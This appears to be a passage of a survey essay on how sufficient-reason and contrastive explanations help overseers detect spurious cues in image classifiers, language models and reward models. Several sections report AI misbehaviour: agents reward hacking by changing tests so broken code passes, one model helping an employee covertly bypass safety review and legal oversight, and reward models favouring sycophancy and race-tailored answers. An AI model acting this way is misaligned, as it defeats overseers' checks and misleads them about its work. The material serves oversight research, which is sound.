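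Like the experiment on alcohol limits, this one compared a set of changes with the same set plus the new values. No group saw sufficient reasons or went without explanations, so the two kinds of explanation it compared may have helped equally or not at all. The task was also easier than an overseer's in one respect, because a crash shows that something has gone wrong.

Delaney and colleagues reversed the usual procedure and asked people to produce the explanations. Participants saw handwritten digits and simple drawings that a neural network had misclassified, and showed how each image would have to differ for the network to classify it correctly. The researchers compared these alterations with ones that software had generated for the same images. People made larger changes than necessary, which brought the image closer to a typical example of the correct class.

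These people were explaining what a 7 or a cat ought to look like, which differs from what the network responds to. If designers copied such explanations, software explaining a healthy patient's routine scan would probably add an opacity and a fever, because typical urgent cases have them. It would leave out the scanner's mark, which is the smaller change and the one an overseer needs to see.

### What people prefer and what they come to believe

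Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) measured only preferences in *From Facts to Foils*, but some of the explanations they tested come close to sufficient reasons. They showed 17 people, recruited through personal contacts, six puzzling events in an automated home or office. In one event, a speaker was playing. The causal explanation was that no meeting was going on and the social room was not empty. The counterfactual explanation was that the speaker would have been off if there had been a meeting.

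The causal explanation lists the conditions of the rule that switched the speaker on. It is a sufficient reason as long as no higher-priority rule could have overridden that one. In another scene, the lights were at 70% brightness because only one person was in the room, but they would have been at 100% if someone had connected a device to the projector. These two explanations have no feature in common, so by the duality theorem they can't be a sufficient reason and a contrastive explanation of the same decision. The presence of one person did not guarantee 70% brightness, since connecting a device would have changed it.

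Participants did not clearly favour either form. They found the language of the causal explanations much clearer (an average rating of 4.24 against 2.94) but rated the content of the counterfactual ones slightly higher (3.65 against 3.53). They tended to prefer causal explanations when short of time, and counterfactual ones when they wanted to change what the system was doing. Trapp and colleagues conclude that a system should offer both, though their sample is too small to support firm conclusions.

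Contrastive explanations can also give people false beliefs about the world. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 people to advise a friend who wanted a higher salary. The participants considered nine factors. Some, such as an advanced degree, plausibly raise salary. Others, such as a penthouse flat, are more likely to result from a high salary, and still others, such as an office plant, have nothing to do with it.

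One group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also read a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone then rated how well each factor predicts salary and whether they would advise Tom to act on it, for instance by buying a plant.

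People who read the explanations were more willing to recommend such actions than the other two groups were. They rated the factors as no more predictive of salary than the second group did, so the explanations seem to have changed their beliefs about what causes a high salary. The effect was fairly small, and it did not appear for education or for working in the private or public sector, which people already believed to affect pay.

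A second experiment, with 271 people, found the effect again and tested a remedy. Some participants read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations described those correlations, not what causes higher salaries. With the note, people who read the explanations were no more willing to recommend the actions than people who saw only the prediction.

The experiments used contrastive explanations with one feature each, which Tešić and Hahn wrote by hand without a real classifier. Participants did not read any sufficient reasons, so it is unclear whether one such as "because he has no office plant" would have misled them as much.

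An overseer could make the same mistake even after noticing a spurious cue. If she reads that a scan would have been urgent with a certain mark on it, she may conclude that the mark has a medical meaning she hadn't known about. A short warning that the classifier has learned correlations would be an easy precaution.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments compared minimal sufficient reasons with minimal contrastive explanations for finding a spurious rule that nobody had pointed out. Researchers could fairly easily do this by training two classifiers on the same features, one that follows a sound rule and one that also relies on a spurious cue, and asking each participant to review one of them. They would need the sound classifier to count false alarms, because participants who object to any classifier they review would also object to the faulty one.

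Participants would all see the same cases and the classifier's decisions. One group would get no explanations, another sufficient reasons, and a third contrastive explanations. The instructions shouldn't mention the cue. At the end, participants would say in their own words what, if anything, was wrong with the way the system decides, and whether they would approve it for use. The researchers should wait until after that to ask which features participants regard as acceptable grounds, because asking earlier would give the cue away. They should still ask because of what Dodge and colleagues found about prior views.

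A sufficient reason should state its guarantee, for example "Any scan with this mark is urgent, whatever else it shows." The causal explanations in the experiment on alcohol limits gave a fact about the person without saying what it guaranteed. With only three features, even a careless reader will notice the mark, so a realistic test should include a model like the neural networks in Ignatiev and colleagues' 2026 experiment, whose sufficient reasons were long enough that a reader could overlook a cue.

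The researchers should also record separately whether each participant saw an explanation that included the cue and whether the participant objected to it. Suppose people review six urgent scans that all have the mark, the opacity and the fever, and the software chooses at random among the minimal explanations. Every contrastive explanation includes the mark, but a sufficient reason includes it only half the time. The chance that all six sufficient reasons leave it out is 1 in 64, so nearly everyone in both groups would see the mark at least once. Any difference in objections between the groups would come mainly from how noticeable the mark was.

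An experiment would need a fairly large sample to give a clear answer. If half of one group and 70% of another caught the fault, it would take about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Dodge and colleagues had about 20 people in each group.

The result could well depend on the scans. When a sufficient reason for one of the six urgent scans includes the mark, it names nothing else, so an overseer could hardly miss it. The contrastive explanations pair the mark with the opacity or the fever, which may make it look like a legitimate reason. For a healthy patient's routine scan, the two forms are reversed. So for both kinds of scan, the form that always includes the mark also names another feature with it, and only an experiment can show whether the guaranteed mention or the added feature matters more to the reader.

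## Spurious cues found in image and text classifiers

Researchers have used both kinds of explanation to find bad rules in trained classifiers. Most of these classifiers were too large for exact methods, so many of the explanations only approximate the formal definitions. The value of a success as evidence about oversight also depends on whether the auditor already suspected the cue and whether a person or a program spotted it. Researchers can find a cue they planted in the training data much more easily than one nobody has thought of.

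### Pixels that are enough

One skin cancer classifier relied on rulers, which dermatologists tend to photograph next to a lesion they already suspect. If the pixels showing the ruler were enough to keep the classifier's answer, an overseer who saw only those pixels would spot the problem. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched for such pixels. In their method, a minimal set S of an image's pixels explains class c if

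f_c(x_S) ≥ τ,

where f_c is the classifier's confidence in c, τ is a threshold such as 0.99, and x_S is the image with every pixel outside S replaced by an average value. The software masks pixels one at a time, always choosing the one that matters least to the classifier's confidence, and builds S from the pixels that last longest. A true sufficient reason covers every way of filling in the other pixels, but this method tries only one.

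The researchers applied it to neural networks trained on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. When a network was at least 99% confident, the set contained on average less than 5% of the pixels, about 50 of 1,024. People could not make out anything meaningful in those pixels.

The high confidence might have been caused by the masking itself, since a mostly blank picture looks nothing like the training images. To test this, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on images reduced to 5% of their pixels, and these networks did almost as well on similarly reduced test images as ordinary networks do on whole ones. They conclude that the scattered pixels carry real statistical patterns in the benchmark, which would explain why ordinary testing doesn't expose the problem. The test doesn't fully establish this, because the original network used the whole image to choose the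 pixels, so the selection itself may encode that network's prediction. The pixels were also specific to the network that chose them. One network classified its own reduced images with 94.8% accuracy, but three others reached only 26% to 29% on the same images.

A program found the pixels without anyone naming a cue in advance. An overseer could not tell from them what the cue was, but she could see that they did not form a picture of a cat. That would be a reason to withhold approval, though nobody would learn from it how to repair the network.

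She would also need to rule out faults in the explanation software. For one network, the pixels selected by the software clustered along the bottom edge of the images, as if the network had learned something about borders. Carter and colleagues found that the clustering came from how their software broke ties between pixels that mattered equally little.

### Single pixels that change the answer

Ignatiev and colleagues came across a cue while studying contrastive explanations in 2020. They had trained an ensemble of decision trees to tell real handwritten digits from fakes produced by a neural network, and it classified 80% of the test images correctly. Two standard tools for ranking pixels by importance gave little insight. One highlighted a blob covering most of the image, and the other, SHAP, highlighted pixels all over it.

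The researchers then listed the contrastive explanations of one real 6 and mapped how often each pixel appeared in them. Most single-pixel explanations were at the edge of the image, so changing one edge pixel was enough to make the classifier call the digit a fake. Pixels in the middle mattered only in pairs. The researchers looked at the fakes again and saw that the generator often left a few grey pixels at the edge, which real digits seldom have.

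The auditors did not suspect this cue beforehand. A program listed the explanations, and people worked out what they meant. The pattern was visible because the explanations were small. The other tools' maps had also marked the edge pixels as important, but mixed in with other important pixels. By duality, every sufficient reason for calling the 6 real must also include all of these edge pixels, but in a longer list where nothing sets them apart.

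Whether the rule was bad depends on the classifier's purpose. Grey edge pixels are good evidence of a fake from this particular generator, but a forger with a better generator would easily get past the classifier.

### Comparing altered images with one's own judgement

An overseer may not need to identify the cue if she can judge whether an altered image belongs in its new class. Suppose software adds the scanner's mark to a healthy patient's scan and the classifier changes its answer to "urgent". A doctor who looks at the altered scan will say the patient is still healthy, and her disagreement with the classifier exposes the fault even if she does not attend to the mark.

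In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) used this idea to build a correction method called counterfactual knowledge distillation. Software alters an image until the classifier changes its answer, and a "teacher" compares the two versions. If the feature that should decide the class has not changed, the altered image goes into the training data with its original label. The classifier is then retrained, and the cycle can repeat.

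The researchers tested the method on five image datasets. They measured accuracy separately for each of the two classes, with and without the cue, and averaged the four results. A classifier that relied entirely on the cue would therefore score about 50%.

| Images | What should decide the class | Spurious cue | Accuracy before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial squares | Brightness of the square | Brightness of the background | 51.1 | 94.5 |
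| Faces, smiling or not | Expression | Copyright tag | 51.3 | 79.6 |
| Faces, blond or not | Hair colour | Sex | 72.7 | 79.1 |
| Tissue samples | Cancer cells | Hospital | 55.3 | 78.7 |
| Ovarian follicles of rats | Layers of cells | Size of the follicle | 65.9 | 83.9 |

The altered images also show what the classifiers had learned. Before correction, the software turned one type of follicle into the other by changing its size. After correction, it changed the inner cells, which biologists use to tell the types apart. In the hair-colour task, the software at first added or removed make-up, a more specific cue than the one the researchers had recorded.

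The researchers knew the cue in all five collections, and in most of the experiments the teacher was a program. This "oracle" was a second classifier, trained on data without the spurious correlation, so it already had the knowledge an overseer would have to supply. Bender and colleagues tried a human teacher only on the artificial squares. Human feedback improved the classifier, though less than the oracle's did, while random feedback ruined it, which shows that the improvement depended on the teacher's judgement. But comparing the brightness of two squares is far easier than deciding whether a tissue sample still shows cancer, and they don't report how many people acted as teachers.

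The results also depended heavily on which software altered the images. With an older program called ACE, accuracy on the squares stayed at 51.1%. Bender and colleagues mention a bias toward features that cover few pixels as one weakness of such programs, and the cue in these images was the background, which covers many.

In *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, Hackstein and Bender (2025) consider where unsuspected cues come from. They imagine a feature present in half of all images and unrelated to the class. With n examples of a rare class, the chance that the feature has the same value in all of them is 2¹⁻ⁿ. For ten examples that is 1 in 512, so among 10,000 such features, about 20 would have the same value in all ten by chance, and nobody could guess in advance which ones.

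Their experiments used at least 100 examples of the rare class. With that many, a perfect match of this kind is practically impossible, but weaker accidental correlations can still occur. Correction with altered images still helped. On smiling faces, with 100 examples of the rare class and 1,000 of the other, it raised the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 77.6% to 89.6%. The teacher was again an oracle. Hackstein and Bender did not specify a cue beforehand in these main tests, but they also don't name the cues they removed, so the evidence that the method found spurious cues is indirect.

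### Explanations made of concepts

People can understand concepts such as "harbour" or "forest" more easily than a list of pixels. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) applies both formal definitions to such concepts. The method uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in the same space. The researchers average CLIP's vectors for several captions about forests to get a "forest" direction. They then translate another network's internal representation of an image into CLIP's space and measure how strongly it points in that direction. To erase the concept, they change the translated representation until this measure is zero, translate it back, and run the rest of the network to classify the image.

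Let z be the image's representation, h the last part of the network and k the original class. A list b of zeros and ones records which concepts to erase (0) and which to keep (1). A set X of concepts is sufficient if

for every b with bⱼ = 1 for all j in X, h(erase(z, b)) = k.

A concept-based sufficient reason is a minimal set of this kind. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts for which erasing some or all of them, and no others, changes the class.

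With vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts, nobody can test every b. The researchers therefore assume that the network is monotonic, meaning that restoring an erased concept never turns the original answer into a different one. They then need only one test, which is to erase everything outside X and check whether the class stays the same. They report evidence for the assumption, but if it fails, a set can pass this test without being sufficient. For example, if the rule is (P ∧ Q ∧ T) ∨ (¬P ∧ ¬Q ∧ T) and all three concepts are present, erasing both P and Q leaves the answer unchanged, so {T} passes. But restoring P alone would change the answer.

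Erasure is also limited because it can remove the scanner's mark from a scan but can't add one. An overseer using it could not discover that adding a mark would make the classifier label a healthy patient's scan urgent.

The study covered CLIP itself and four other networks, which classified either animals and objects or satellite images. Some of the sufficient reasons are easy to object to because they describe the background. For certain images, "harbour" was enough for the answer "ship", and "forest" was enough for "deer". One contrastive explanation for a deer combined "rack", which may refer to antlers, with a negative value for "industrial". This explanation and the "forest" one must come from different images, since they have no concept in common.

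The researchers did not look for particular cues but could find only those in the vocabulary. A program produced the explanations, and the language model Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each concept was relevant to the class. Most explanations leaned towards relevant concepts, but a considerable share mixed relevant and irrelevant ones.

"Fairy" and "coal" were among the most widely applicable explanations for CLIP's correct recognition of farmland in satellite images. It is hard to tell whether CLIP uses a strange cue or whether the direction labelled "fairy" also represents something else, such as a texture. The VGG networks had the most implausible explanations, and the researchers suggest that this may be partly due to poor translation into CLIP's space. An overseer should treat such an explanation as a hypothesis to test, for instance by altering real images.

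### Testing suspected cues in text

Text has the advantage that a program can often check for a cue exactly. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the whole search. They applied it to BERT and RoBERTa, two language models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The search has four main steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false.
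2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a particular label, first in one part of the data and then in another.
3. The program looks at examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. It checks whether the classifier still gives the pattern's usual label more often than it does when the pattern is absent.
4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and another language model checks the result. The pattern counts as exploited if the classifier's probability for the usual label falls by more than 0.03 on average and the fall is statistically significant.

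The third step resembles a test of sufficiency, because it checks whether the cue can produce the label without proper grounds. The fourth step is contrastive, although the rewriting only has to lower the probability, not change the answer.

Ten patterns remained after the second step. BERT exploited nine of them and RoBERTa six. Neither model exploited the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, even though it raised the odds of a contradiction about tenfold. An overseer who had examined only the training data would have wrongly concluded that both models exploited it. When the researchers used the exploited patterns to retrain BERT, its accuracy on a test designed to catch reliance on shared words rose by 12.6 percentage points, to 65%.

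Film reviews served as a control. Words such as "awful" correlate with negative reviews because they express the reviewer's opinion. In the fourth step, the classifier exploited none of the 13 such patterns tested, which is the expected result if it responds to the meaning of a review rather than to a particular word.

Programs did all the detecting, without being given a list of cues. People only checked the rewriting, and found that 94 of 100 accepted examples had kept their correct label. But the test wasn't fully blind, because Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa on the grounds that earlier research had established their shortcuts, and the language model that proposed the patterns may have learned about that research in training. The method also can't find cues that can't be expressed in a line of code, such as a writing style. Rewriting often removes several patterns together,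 so the measured effect may overstate the influence of any one of them.

### When nobody knows the cue

The most direct evidence on unsuspected cues concerns other kinds of explanation. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested heat maps, scores for chosen concepts, and lists of the training images that most influenced a decision. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background to one class of training images.

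The test for whether a model relied on the cue was to add it to images that the model had put in other classes and count how many moved to the cue's class. A model counted as faulty if more than 85% moved and sound if fewer than 10% did. For each image that moves, the cue alone is a contrastive explanation. A contrastive test therefore settles whether a model relies on a given cue, but the difficulty is knowing which cue to test.

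Heat maps highlighted the tag when the researchers knew about it and looked at X-rays that contained it. But the maps also tended to highlight the tag when the model didn't use it, and they did poorly on the blur even when the researchers knew to look for it. Adebayo and colleagues also compared faulty and sound models on X-rays without the tag, as an auditor unaware of the cue might, and concluded that the heat maps did not reveal the fault.

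They then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious cues and told the others nothing. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
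|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, heat maps and concept scores lowered its median rating from around "probably" to the middle of the scale. That might make a careful overseer look further, but it falls far short of finding the fault.

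Adebayo and colleagues did not test sufficient reasons or contrastive explanations, so these results don't carry over to them directly. Both might do better than heat maps on images without the cue, because a heat map can't easily highlight something that isn't there, whereas every sufficient reason for the healthy patient's routine scan includes the absence of the scanner's mark. However, the software can state this only if the mark is on its list of features. Participants who saw a heat map also had the same difficulty as anyone reading a long sufficient reason, because they had to recognise an unexpected item as a bad ground.

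Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information about unknown cues than people notice, and that Adebayo and colleagues' measures are hard to interpret. The heat-map comparison on X-rays without the tag supports the second point. For three of the four methods, the maps of faulty and sound models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by Adebayo and colleagues' own rule of thumb. So the maps differed, but it is unclear whether they differed more than the maps of two sound models would.

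Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models for each cue on simple computer-generated shapes. They used explanations from 70 models of each type to train a detector, a program that guesses from an explanation whether the model behind it is faulty. They then tested it on the remaining 60 models, where random guessing would be right half the time. With heat maps of three-dimensional shapes, the detector was right in at least 98.7% of cases for all three cues. It did almost as well with heat maps of images that lacked the cue and came from unrelated classes, even though the researchers could see no sign of the fault in those maps. With concept scores, accuracy on the same shapes was much lower, between 57% and 72%.

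This is impressive, but the cue was unknown only in a limited sense, because the detector had been trained on dozens of models with exactly the same fault. A hospital that has never thought about its scanner's mark can't train 70 classifiers that rely on it. Cardozo and colleagues show that the explanations contain the information. A detector that could recognise new kinds of fault would be very useful to an overseer, but they did not test one or run an experiment with people.

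Methods that compare altered images with a teacher's judgement look more promising, because the teacher only has to know the right answer. In 2026, Delzer and Bender compared five ways of correcting image classifiers, using little data and very strong spurious correlations, and found counterfactual knowledge distillation the most consistently effective. It was also the only one that didn't need labels showing which images contain the cue. Both researchers had helped write the 2025 paper on the method, so an independent comparison would be more persuasive. They also found that choosing between corrected models was unreliable when the validation data contained very few images that broke the usual link between cue and class. A hospital with almost no marked scans of healthy patients would have the same trouble judging whether a correction had worked.

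## Explaining language models and reward models

Suppose the hospital replaces its scan classifier with a language model that reads a patient's whole record and writes a recommendation. A record in prose has no fixed list of features. An overseer could treat each word, sentence or fact as a feature, but deleting a sentence usually changes several facts at once. There is no fixed list of outputs either, and if every different output counted as a different decision, replacing "promptly" with "quickly" would change the decision. The overseer therefore has to choose a behaviour to explain, such as recommending urgent treatment, and sort the outputs by whether they show it.

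Large language models are also too big for formal guarantees. They have billions of parameters, and no solver can check every way of rewriting a patient's record for a model of that size. The neural networks in Ignatiev and colleagues' 2026 experiment were tiny by comparison.

The same prompt can also produce different answers, so *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models' explanations of their own answers, warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence. In practice, both forms of explanation therefore rely on rates. Let p(x) be the share of a model's responses to prompt x that show the behaviour being explained. An edit that turns x into x′ supports a contrastive explanation if p(x′) is much lower than p(x). Part of a prompt looks sufficient if p stays high when an experimenter rewrites the rest, though they can try only a few of the possible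 rewrites.

Besides parts of the prompt, someone can change or hold fixed a sentence of the reasoning a model writes before its answer, an action an AI agent takes partway through a task, or the activity of a component inside the network.

### Testing edits to a prompt

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated the search for prompt edits that change a model's answers. A model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each. A second language model reads the answers, picks out an unexpected behaviour and runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt and sampling new answers in each. One investigation costs about one or two dollars.

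In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain an animation script containing a function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigating model renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 answers. Renaming doesn't change what the code does, so Gemma had relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

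The names are a contrastive explanation with one feature. Further edits showed what mattered about them: "upper" and "lower" also caused the error, but "multiplier" and "offset" did not. To show that the names were sufficient, the investigator would have had to keep them and vary the rest of the script.

Another case came closer to doing this. A model converting code to MATLAB replaced the user's data with a sine wave. It did the same in other MATLAB prompts, which suggests that the mention of MATLAB was sufficient. It never did so with R or JavaScript, which is the contrastive evidence.

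Some of the behaviours would matter a great deal to an overseer. One model helped an employee covertly bypass safety review and legal oversight, and the experiments traced this to a standing instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold", which few people would have suspected in advance. However, Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, and treat only the measured effects of the edits as established.

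### Asking the model what would have changed its answer

Asking the model itself for the smallest edit that would change its answer would take less work. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested seven models on this in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025). They used tasks with only two to four features, such as predicting from age and education whether someone earns more than $50,000. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could run the model on all of them and find the closest input that got a different answer.

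When the models weren't asked for the smallest edit, they usually gave edits that worked but were far too large. Asked how a house would have to differ to be worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 gave the largest possible house in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest edit, the models mostly changed too little. On the income task, the share of edits that changed the answer fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, the models found a smallest edit 14.9% of the time, up from 2.9%. Random variation doesn't explain the failures, since in a check on one model, 91.4% of the edits that had failed still failed under all 50 rewordings of the task.

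An edit that is too large is more useful to an overseer than one that is too small. If a large edit changes the answer, software can shrink it by undoing the unnecessary parts, much as the deletion procedure frees unnecessary features. An edit that doesn't change the answer is a false statement about the model, and she may learn nothing from it. She can find out which kind she has by running the model once on the edited question. She should do this in a new conversation, because *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) reports that a model's answer to the edited question depends heavily on whether the original answer and the request for an edit are still in its context.

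Larger models may be better at this. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences. Each doubling of a model's size was associated with a 12 percentage point increase in the share of edits that changed its answer. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear relationship with general ability, but their test was stricter because they could check whether an edit was the smallest that would change the answer. Both experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

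Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify the reasons for their answers before editing. The resulting edits agreed more closely with the words that people had marked as evidence, but were less likely to change the models' answers. This combination is bad for an overseer, because a model that edits only what people consider relevant will leave spurious cues unedited.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

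Models more often explain themselves in ordinary prose, without proposing an edit. One way to test such an explanation is to see whether it helps a reader predict the model's answers to slightly different questions, a property that researchers call counterfactual simulatability. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure it by

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

where A₀ is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and A₁ the share with it. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it has closed 30% of the gap to perfect prediction.

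They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of questions about topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The predictors were five other language models. Explanations closed 11% to 37% of the gap, depending on the model. A model's own explanation also helped more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, though only by two to four percentage points. But 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

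In one of those cases, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. This explanation had the form of a sufficient reason, because it implied that equal numbers guarantee inaction whatever else is true. But when the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve, which refuted the explanation. An overseer would want to know that the men died in both versions.

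Most of the altered questions in this experiment were real records that differed from the original in at most two features. Using real records keeps the questions realistic, but a test built this way from the hospital's records could include a marked scan of a healthy patient only if the records contain one.

Karvonen and colleagues asked an AI predictor which edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, and gave it three tools that turn the model's internal activity into readable descriptions. The predictor did no better with any of the tools than it did from reading the conversation alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but one tool's descriptions identified the feature as the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Training a model on the results of such experiments did make it better at predicting how new edits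 would affect its own behaviour.

The results for human readers are much weaker. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions and asked them to predict its answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Gajcin and Dusparic's participants also became more confident without getting better at diagnosing crashes.

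AI judges gained far more in Hong and Roth's tests, about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. Their yes/no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, so they are poor stand-ins for human readers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the type of task also matters: explanations helped with predicting news summaries but left much room for improvement with medical suggestions.

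### What reward models prefer

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. Training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common, so a spurious rule in the reward model can carry over into the language model's behaviour. Reward models suit contrastive explanation because they compare answers to the same prompt, so when someone asks why one answer scored higher, the lower-scoring answer is the foil.

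Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, had GPT-4o rewrite each answer along 15 attributes, such as harmlessness and verbosity, making the preferred answer worse or the rejected one better. If a rewrite reverses the reward model's preference, the attribute matters to that comparison. If it doesn't, the result is an "even if" statement like those of Darwiche and Hirth, for example that the answer would have won even if it had been less polite. Repeating this over many pairs shows how often changing each attribute reverses the preference.

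In one example, two reward models both scored an answer that withheld private information about a phone number above one that tried to identify the number's owner. The first model's ranking reversed when the winning answer was made less appropriate, relevant or assertive, among other changes. Of the five changes that lowered the second model's score most, only those to sensitivity and informativeness reversed its ranking. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model's ranking depended on privacy, while the first's depended on the answer's manner and helpfulness. Both models ranked the original pair the same way, just as the faulty and sound scan classifiers give the same result for a patient with every symptom.

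The second model also had faults. When it compared answers about betting on dog fights, it gave the refusal a higher score after GPT-4o added language disrespectful to the user. The models in these examples had only 0.4 billion parameters, but the researchers found similar preferences in two models with 8 billion.

A fixed list of 15 attributes can't reveal a preference that nobody thought to list. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a language model to propose reasons freely after reading both answers. They added the behaviour each reason named to the losing answer, which roughly tests whether it is enough to raise a score. They also removed it from the winning answer, which tests whether the high score depended on it.

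Between 38% and 48% of the proposed reasons passed both tests, depending on the models involved, compared with 19% to 23% for Jiang and colleagues' method and 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without special training. More than half of the best system's reasons still failed, even though a reason could pass without reversing the preference. An overseer should see the test results next to each reason.

Researchers can test the effect of a protected feature by changing it in the prompt, without rewriting the answer. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a test that gave a reward model the same answer under two prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute. Answers that a language model had written for prompts about white people scored 0.331 points higher under the white version of the prompt than under the black version. Answers written for the black version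 also scored higher under the white version, but by only 0.153 points.

The part of this difference that applies to every answer has no effect on GRPO, a common training method, because GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt. But the gap between 0.331 and 0.153 means that the reward model favours answers tailored to the race mentioned in the prompt, so training rewards the language model for tailoring them. An overseer who looked only at the average difference would have worried about the part that doesn't affect training.

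Such faults also occur in high-quality reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five and found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, as well as biases related to answer order and towards the styles of particular models.

### Comparing runs to catch reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task, for instance by changing a program's tests so that broken code passes. The score looks normal or better, so someone has to find the fault in the record of what the agent did. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) asked whether AI detectors find reward hacking more easily when they can compare several runs.

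The benchmark has 517 coding runs, of which 249 are clean. A language model wrote the runs, and three software engineers checked them. The detectors received each run alone or in a group of five or ten. GPT-5.2, the best detector, scored 45% on single runs and 63% in the best group setting. These are F1 scores averaged over hacked and clean runs, not the share of hacks caught. Detectors also identified the type of hack better when more of the other runs in the group were clean.

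Comparison may not explain the whole gain. Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged a clean run when it judged runs one at a time, but it missed most of the hacks, and it gained the most from groups of ten, 34 percentage points. A detector that cautious could improve simply by flagging more runs when its task is to find the odd ones out. The benchmark is also designed to give each run its own scenario, so the runs in a group generally differ in much more than whether the agent cheated. Lipton advises choosing a similar case as the foil, which suggests that comparing several attempts at one task would be better. Deshpande and colleagues tested grouping only on AI detectors, so it is unknown whether it would help human reviewers.

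Comparing transcripts can't help if the evidence isn't in them. *BenchShield* (2026) describes a test in which an AI judge read 40 runs one at a time, with the task description and the outcome but no record of how the agent had earned its score. The judge's accuracy was 36.4%; it missed 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. To settle such cases, people also consulted the grading program and the record of what it had received, which show whether a suspicious action affected the score.

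Software can delete one action at a time from the record of a run and measure how much a detector's score for suspected hacking falls. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) reports that in hacked runs, about 54% of the total effect came from the first fifth of the run. This could help an overseer decide where to start reading. But it explains only the detector's score, because the agent doesn't rerun the task without the deleted action.

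### Restoring and corrupting internal components

Researchers can run the same two tests on the parts of a network. Suppose one component of a scan-reading network responds to the scanner's mark. To test whether its activity is enough for the label "urgent", a researcher runs the network on a healthy patient's unmarked scan but replaces the component's activity with its activity on a marked scan. If the label becomes "urgent", that activity was enough, at least with the rest of the network in that state. To test whether that activity is necessary for the label, she runs the network on a marked scan and replaces the component's activity with its activity on an unmarked one.

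Suppose the network follows the rule S ∨ (A ∧ B), so it calls a scan urgent if the scan has the mark, or if the patient has both an opacity and a fever. A researcher who tried the second test only on a patient with an opacity and a fever would wrongly conclude that the component doesn't matter, because that scan stays urgent without the mark.

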